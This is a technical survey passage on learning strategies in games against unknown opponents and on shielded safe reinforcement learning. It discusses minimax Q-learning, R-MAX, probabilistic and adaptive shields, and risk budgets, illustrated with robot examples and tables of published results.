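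The learner has solved a different problem from the planner's. In the interface that Alur and colleagues describe, step(a) returns only the next state, so the driver's reply is part of the environment. If the driver chooses based only on the current position, perhaps with some randomness, the environment is an MDP. Asadi and Chatterjee construct this MDP by averaging the transition probabilities over the moves of the player whose strategy is fixed. The learning guarantees from the earlier sections apply to this MDP, but only for finding the best reply to that one driver.

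Training against a perfect opponent does not fix this. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, give an example with two positions, a and b. The player at a wants a low long-run average cost, and the player at b wants a high one. Each can stay put or move to the other position. If the player at a always stays, which is optimal, the player at b does equally well by staying or moving. But moving to a is a mistake against another optimal strategy, in which the player at a moves back to b. A learner trained only against the first strategy has no reason to avoid this mistake. Dorfman and Zwick also prove that, up to polynomial factors, finding an optimal strategy for one player is as hard with an optimal strategy for the other player as without one.

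### Why more games do not help

A variation on the warehouse example shows that the problem is missing information rather than a poor choice of algorithm. In warehouse A, the driver can block the aisle forever but not the ramp, and in warehouse B the reverse is true. The training driver never blocks either route, so the two warehouses produce the same data.

The robot should take the ramp in A and the aisle in B. If it takes the aisle with probability x, it can guarantee success with probability 1 − x in A and x in B. At least one of these probabilities is no more than 0.5, although the right choice would guarantee success with probability 1.

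The impossibility proof for F h also used two environments that look alike, but the learner could distinguish them with a long enough sample whenever p was above zero. In this game even an infinite sample would not be enough, so the learner cannot converge, even in the limit, to a strategy that is optimal against every opponent.

A learner can derive a guarantee against every opponent from samples only if it has a complete list of the opponent's possible moves. With this list, the learner can tell which moves it has not yet seen and treat each one as a loss until it observes the result. If each move has a fixed result, any guarantee computed this way is correct. If results are random, the learner also needs enough trials of each move and a fact such as p_min, a lower bound on the probability of any possible result, to rule out unseen results.

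A list of the opponent's moves may not be enough to win. If the learner knows that the driver can block both routes but has never seen what happens after a block, it has to treat both routes as losing, so the value it can guarantee is 0. It can guarantee more only if someone makes the driver block, so that the learner sees the result, or tells the learner the rules.

Planning against the adversary in an interval MDP protects the robot from errors in the estimated probabilities, but not from a human opponent's move that is missing from both the samples and the model.

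### Large games with known rules

A game can also be too large to search even when its rules are fully known. Chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions, and a computer that processed a billion per second would need about 10^35 seconds to visit them all. The attractor is still well defined, and a program given the rules and enough time and memory could compute it.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) proves that neither player can force a win in checkers, a game with about 5 × 10^20 positions. The proof combines backward computation from the end of the game with forward search from the start. The result holds against every opponent because the program had the complete list of legal moves.

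AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network estimated the value of positions and suggested promising moves, and a search used the rules to work out where each move led. The games were too large to search completely, so AlphaZero searched only a tiny fraction of the positions. It did not have to discover which moves an opponent could make, because the rules specified them.

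Self-play with known rules does not guarantee strong play against every opponent either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play in a similar way. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Its moves were all legal and KataGo could have considered them, but KataGo's training games had not prepared it for that style of play.

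When the rules are known, a program can look for such weaknesses without waiting for an opponent to find them. It fixes the learned strategy and computes the opponent's best reply, which is a one-player problem. For mean-payoff games, Dorfman and Zwick note that this takes polynomial time, although finding an optimal strategy may take longer. In the warehouse, the program fixes "take the aisle" and immediately finds that the driver should block. For chess, the same check is too large to complete, but more computing power allows a more thorough search. When the rules are unknown, more computing power cannot reveal a move that was never sampled.

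### Learning in stochastic games

Some learning algorithms are designed to play against an opponent, and their guarantees depend on who picks the opponent's moves during training. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved the R-MAX theorem for zero-sum stochastic games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The opponent picks its own moves, and the learner sees them and knows which moves are possible. The learner is optimistic about every combination of moves that it has not seen often enough.

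Because of this optimism, the learner in the warehouse uses the aisle as long as the driver clears it. Once the driver blocks it, the learner records the result and, after a reset, takes the ramp. R-MAX guarantees a near-optimal average reward during learning, but it does not guarantee that the current strategy is safe against a move the opponent has not yet made.

*Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wen and Topcu, 2016) builds on R-MAX. The learner must satisfy an LTL formula with probability 1 against every opponent and also earn a near-optimal discounted reward. The method only covers formulas that some strategy can satisfy with probability 1 and that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, such as G F check but not F G up.

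The learner does not know the transition probabilities or rewards, but it needs to know the transition graph, including the opponent's moves. As in an MDP, the guarantee of success with probability 1 depends only on the graph, and the learner uses samples to improve the reward. It learns online, as in R-MAX, so the opponent picks its own moves.

Other methods start without the graph and use minimax Q-learning, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994. In a turn-based game, it differs from ordinary Q-learning in how it values the next position:

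V(s′) = max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) if the learner moves at s′, and

V(s′) = min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) if the opponent does.

Suppose the training driver blocks on 1 per cent of turns in the aisle. Ordinary Q-learning averages over the driver's moves, so it values the aisle at about 0.980 and keeps choosing it. Minimax Q-learning computes values as if the driver always made the most harmful move seen so far. Blocking leads back to the same position, so the discount factor alone drives the aisle's value towards 0. The robot then takes the ramp, which is worth at least 0.99³, or 0.970.

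Minimax Q-learning converges only if both players keep trying every move at every position. In practice, the training program picks the moves for both players, because an ordinary opponent might never make some moves.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) turns a parity game into a family of reachability games that this algorithm can solve. One way is to end the game at random after each move, with a win for an even priority and a loss for an odd one, and to make higher priorities much more likely to end it. Suppose priority 2 ends the game with probability 0.01 and priority 1 with probability 0.0001. A run that has priority 2 on every tenth move and priority 1 otherwise satisfies the parity condition, and it wins the new game with probability about 0.92. If priority 2 occurs only on every thousandth move, the run still satisfies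 the parity condition, but its probability of winning the new game falls to about 0.09.

Hahn and colleagues prove that the value of the reachability game approaches that of the parity game as their parameter tends to 0. How small the parameter has to be depends on the unknown environment, as with the rewards for MDPs, so the result gives no PAC guarantee.

Bozkurt, Wang, Zavlanos and Pajic obtained a similar result with discounted rewards in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2021). Their method finds an optimal strategy for a Rabin automaton with a single pair when the discount factors are close enough to 1, but with several pairs it gives only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. They removed the single-pair restriction in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (2024) by using a parity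 automaton, with separate rewards and discount factors for its priorities.

A finite-sample guarantee again requires an additional fact about the environment. The 2026 extension of the conditional-distance method to turn-based games uses a bound on how long successful runs take, and Ashok and colleagues' algorithm uses p_min. Neither fact can replace observations of the opponent's moves, by the two-warehouse argument.

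| Method | Who picks the opponent's moves in training | What the learner is promised |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | the opponent | near-optimal average reward while it learns |
| Wen and Topcu | the opponent | success with probability 1 against every opponent, and near-optimal reward |
| Hahn and colleagues | the training program | the right value in the limit, for a small enough parameter |
| Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues | the training program | an optimal strategy in the limit, for high enough discount factors |

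A training program can usually control both players only in a simulator, where a programmer has decided what the opponent can do. Minimax Q-learning then protects the robot against every driver the simulator can represent. If the simulator has no action for parking across the ramp, the learned strategy may fail when a driver parks there, just as the strategy trained against a driver who never blocked the aisle may fail when the aisle is blocked.

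## Staying safe while learning, without resets

A simulator lets a training program try a harmful move and start again, but a physical robot may not get a second attempt. A planner has a model of where each move leads, so it can identify losing positions without entering them, while a learner has to take an action to find out its result.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot must leave a room through one of two identical doors. One leads to the depot and the other to a pit with no way out. In world 1 the pit is behind the left door, and in world 2 it is behind the right. Nothing inside the room differs between the two worlds, so the robot chooses the left door with the same probability x in both. It ends up in the pit with probability x in world 1 and 1 − x in world 2. These add up to 1, so in at least one world the robot has at least a one-half chance of ending up in the pit. A planner with the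 model always picks the door to the depot.

Spending longer in the room doesn't help the robot, because it can learn where the pit is only by making a choice it can't undo. Ten such rooms in a row have 1,024 possible arrangements of pits, and each sequence of choices gets the robot safely through exactly one of them. So whatever its strategy, the robot has at most a 1/1,024 chance of reaching the end in at least one arrangement.

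Knowing the transition graph solves the problem only if each door always leads to the same place. Suppose one door leads to the pit with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. Both worlds then have the same graph and the same p_min, and the robot's probabilities of ending up in the pit in the two worlds still add up to 1.

Measuring a small risk is dangerous too. Ruling out a 1 per cent risk with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 trials, as in the running example, and if the risk is real, those trials will probably include an accident.

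With a reset, the robot could try one door, find out where it leads and return to the room. Many of the earlier guarantees depend on resets. The interface of Alur and colleagues includes reset(), and the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, the regret-free algorithm and ω-PAC all restart from the initial state. A generative model is an even stronger assumption, because it allows sampling what is behind a door without sending the robot through. R-MAX can learn without resets, but it is optimistic, so it treats an untried door as the best possible choice.

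The PAC guarantees also cover only the quality of the learned policies, so they allow any number of accidents during learning. To avoid these accidents, the robot needs either some prior information about the doors or a way to learn about them from a safe position, for example through a window.

### How a shield works

A shield uses information supplied in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning, adapting a 2015 method by Roderick Bloem and co-authors for correcting reactive systems while they run. The designer supplies a safety specification and a finite model of how the environment can behave. A program then computes the shield before learning starts:

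1. Translate the specification into an automaton that enters an error state as soon as a violation occurs.
2. Combine this automaton with the model into a game. At each step the environment picks any label the model allows, and the agent picks an action.
3. Compute the winning region, which is everything outside the environment's attractor of the error state.
4. In each position, allow exactly those actions that keep the game inside the winning region.

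Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

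The shield can be applied in two ways. A pre-emptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. In both cases the shield and the environment together form another MDP, so a learner that converges to an optimal policy in ordinary MDPs will converge to the best policy the shield allows. A post-posed shield has to stay in place after training, since the learned policy may still pick unsafe actions.

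Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive around a block. With the shield, the car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

### What the shield has to know

The model must cover everything relevant to safety. It can be coarse. The car's shield, for example, tracked only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. But the model must allow for everything the real environment can do, including every move by another agent. If water can enter the tank at 3 litres per second but the model's rate is only 2, opening the valve at 93 litres may cause an overflow.

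The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues only has to keep the agent safe in environments that fit the model. Once the observed labels contradict the model, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action. A designer who wants the robot to stop instead has to add this separately.

The labels must be correct too. In an experiment with the video game Seaquest, the learner saw only screen images, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A physical submarine would have to rely on its sensors for these values.

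A shield therefore reintroduces the planning assumptions for the safety part of the task, while the reward and everything irrelevant to safety can remain unknown. Alshiekh and colleagues call some model of this kind unavoidable, as can be seen in the example of the two doors. If all the model specifies is that either door may lead to the pit, the shield has to block both. If the robot can wait in the room forever, it stays safe but never reaches the depot. If it cannot wait, the room is outside the winning region and no shield can guarantee safety.

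### Constraints that no single action violates

Shields of this kind enforce only safety specifications, so they cannot enforce G F check, which no finite delay violates. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) studies how a learner can earn a high average reward while satisfying any omega-regular specification. The learner knows the transition graph and a lower bound on p_min, but not the probabilities or the rewards.

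Before learning starts, a program uses the graph to remove every state from which the agent cannot enforce the specification. For a safety specification, any ordinary learner could then take over. For G F check, the learner also has to keep returning to the check.

Suppose a robot can deliver parcels by two routes with unknown average rewards, and must also perform a check infinitely often, which earns nothing. The robot tries both routes for a fixed period, then repeats a cycle of K deliveries by the better-looking route and one check. If that route earns 0.8 per delivery and K is 99, the average reward is 0.792 per step. A larger K brings the average closer to 0.8, and the robot still checks infinitely often. Křetínský and colleagues point out that replacing this kind of requirement with a safety specification can reduce the reward far more. For example, requiring a check every second step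 would halve the robot's average reward.

For an environment that forms a single end component, they prove that a learner with finite memory can satisfy the specification with probability 1 and, with probability at least 1 − γ, earn an average reward within ε of the best possible, where the user chooses ε and γ. With unlimited memory, the learner can satisfy the specification on every run and, again with probability at least 1 − γ, come within ε of the best reward achievable under that stricter requirement.

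The stricter version needs a fallback. Suppose the action with the higher reward reaches a required state with probability one half at each step. On an endlessly unlucky run, the agent would never get there. The learner therefore works in increasingly long episodes, and if one passes without a visit to the required state, it switches permanently to a strategy that is certain to satisfy the specification. If the first episode has 10 steps and each later one is a step longer, the probability of ever switching is below 0.002.

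These guarantees are the best possible in general. In one of their examples, two regions satisfy the specification, and the agent may pass through the state between them only finitely often. It therefore has to commit to one region after finitely many samples, so there is always some chance that it picks the one with the lower reward. The learning phase may also be very long, because their bound on the number of exploration episodes grows exponentially with the number of states.

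### Learning the shield's probabilities

A shield that guarantees safety against every possible outcome may block too many actions, and if every action carries some risk, it blocks them all. Probabilistic shields instead allow actions whose risk stays below a threshold, but computing that risk requires transition probabilities.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates these probabilities while the agent learns. The user supplies the finite list of states and the transition graph. Every 1,000 episodes, the program turns the observed transitions into probability intervals and recomputes the shield. The shield allows an action if, in the worst case within the intervals, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those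 whose probability of staying safe is within 0.01 of the highest.

At first the intervals are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe. The shield can therefore block actions simply because the agent has hardly tried them, which prevents it from collecting the data that would show they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by ignoring the shield on 5 per cent of steps and choosing at random from all actions. They found that without these random steps, the agent tends to stop exploring once the shield has accepted one route. But a random action may send the robot into the pit, and training can then continue only because every episode restarts from the initial state.

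They tested the method on five environments with between 202 and 2,000 states, with 100 repetitions each. In most of them, the agent committed about as many violations during training as it did with a shield computed from the true probabilities. The number of steps the shield looks ahead mattered a great deal in two environments, Crossroads and Gravity. In Crossroads, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps, and the road with the higher reward is risky. In Gravity, the agent collects rewards near a well that may pull it in.

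| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

The figures are for the final policies. In a third environment, which simulates collision avoidance between aircraft, 8.3 per cent of episodes were unsafe despite the 5 per cent threshold. The shield doesn't enforce this threshold over a whole episode, partly because it doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken. An agent that takes ten separate risks of 5 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of an accident. The method has no theorem about safety during training.

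### Keeping a budget of risk

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prevent risks from accumulating by giving the agent a violation budget. The budget starts at the total probability of violation that the user permits. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each of these budgets must cover the worst-case risk that remains in that state even under the safest policy, and the expected budget after the move must not exceed the current one.

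Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 0.05, and an action may take it onto an icy bridge, where even the best policy carries a risk of 0.2. If the learned interval for the probability of reaching the bridge is 0.1 to 0.2, the worst-case risk is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is within the budget, so the shield can allow the action. If the interval extends to 0.3, the worst-case risk is 0.06 and the shield blocks the action. More data can make an action available by narrowing the interval.

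Before training, the method learns the intervals, which define a robust MDP over a finite safety abstraction. The user supplies a simulator that can sample every state and action, along with either the transition graph or p_min. If all the intervals are correct, every policy that follows the shield violates the specification with at most the permitted probability, both during and after training. In the experiments, the intervals were all correct with probability at least 0.95. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if the intervals are narrow and the abstraction meets further conditions, the best policy that follows the shield earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy.

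The tests used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, on variants of three environments. With the smallest samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the required probability. With enough data, the robust shields met it in every environment, while shields based on observed frequencies alone often did not. The theorem is stronger evidence than these tests, because each measurement used only 15 episodes, and even if all 15 were safe, that would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 18 per cent.

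The guarantee does not cover data collection. Sampling both doors in a simulator is harmless, but without a simulator someone would have to send a robot through them.

### Learning from a safe position

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, also address safety during data collection. An expert writes a model with unknown parameters or functions and proves that a family of controllers is safe whenever those unknowns lie within certain bounds. The shield starts with cautious bounds, then tightens them during operation using noisy measurements, which lets it allow more actions.

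One of their models describes a train that must stop before a fixed point, although its exact braking strength is unknown. At speed v and with guaranteed deceleration b, the train needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If the initial bounds guarantee only 0.5 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 20 metres per second must start braking 400 metres before the point. If measurements raise the guaranteed value to 0.8, 250 metres are enough. The train can collect these measurements without ever relying on its brakes being better than the worst case.

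Each new bound has a small probability of being wrong, which the shield subtracts from a fixed safety budget ε. When the budget runs out, the bounds no longer change. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run, including training, is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof assumes that the model fits the environment, the initial bounds are true and the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe. The learner may choose which measurements to combine, but only before it sees their values, because otherwise it could keep the favourable ones and discard the rest.

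The table shows averages for three of their tasks, with 80,000 training steps for the first and 400,000 for the others. The budget was 0.001 for the first task and 10⁻⁷ per episode for the others.

| Task | Training crashes without a shield | Training crashes with the adaptive shield | Return without a shield | Return with fixed bounds | Return with the adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
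| Train on a hill | 110.7 | 0 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Crossing a river at night | 325.7 | 0 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Avoiding another aircraft | 987.0 | 0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The river task is a version of the two doors with a window. A robot with a lamp that lights a small area has to find a bridge in the dark. It learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and walk along the bank until it saw the bridge. When the bounds were fixed, it could not use what it saw, so it never learned to cross.

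### Generating the model from code

The remaining obstacle is writing a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, by Pranger and Könighofer (2026), presents a toolkit that generates one automatically from the definition of a grid world. The model includes slippery tiles with their probabilities and treats other agents as opponents that may make any move the program allows. The model and the simulator agree because they come from the same definition.

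In one test, the agent had to cross slippery ground next to lava. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents fell in only a few times and soon earned high rewards. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal fairly often, but it fell in throughout training. The shield's guarantee is as strong as one from a handwritten model because nothing is estimated from samples.

The automatic step works only for the toolkit's own environments. For other environments, the user has to write a model and a function that translates observations into the model's states. The current tools also list every state, which limits them to small models.

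| Method | What the user supplies | Safety guarantee during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | a model of every safety-relevant possibility | no violations |
| Brorholt and colleagues | states, transition graph and resets | none |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | a finite abstraction, a simulator, and the graph or p_min | violation probability below the limit if the learned intervals are correct |
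| Feng and colleagues | a parametric model, true initial bounds and a safety proof | the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε |
| Pranger and Könighofer | the definition of a grid world | risk limits computed from the exact model |

### Could the designer have planned instead?

In some of the published examples, anyone who can build the shield's model could plan with it and skip the learning. In their grid-world experiments, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the shield a precise model of the environment, and the task was to visit coloured regions in a given order, so a planner could have solved it directly. The same applies to the toolkit's grid worlds, where the generated model already contains the layout and all the probabilities.

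For the water tank, by contrast, the model is enough to plan a controller that never lets it overflow or run dry, but the heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way. Many controllers are safe, and the learner can find out only from experience which of them uses the least energy. In the experiment, the shielded learners found an optimal policy sooner than the unshielded ones.

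A safety model can also be far smaller than a model of the whole task. Planning a high score in Seaquest would require a model of how every enemy and diver moves, but the shield's two rules involve only depth, oxygen and the number of divers on board. The objection holds when the safety specification is the whole task, because any policy that follows the shield then satisfies the specification and the learner has nothing left to learn.
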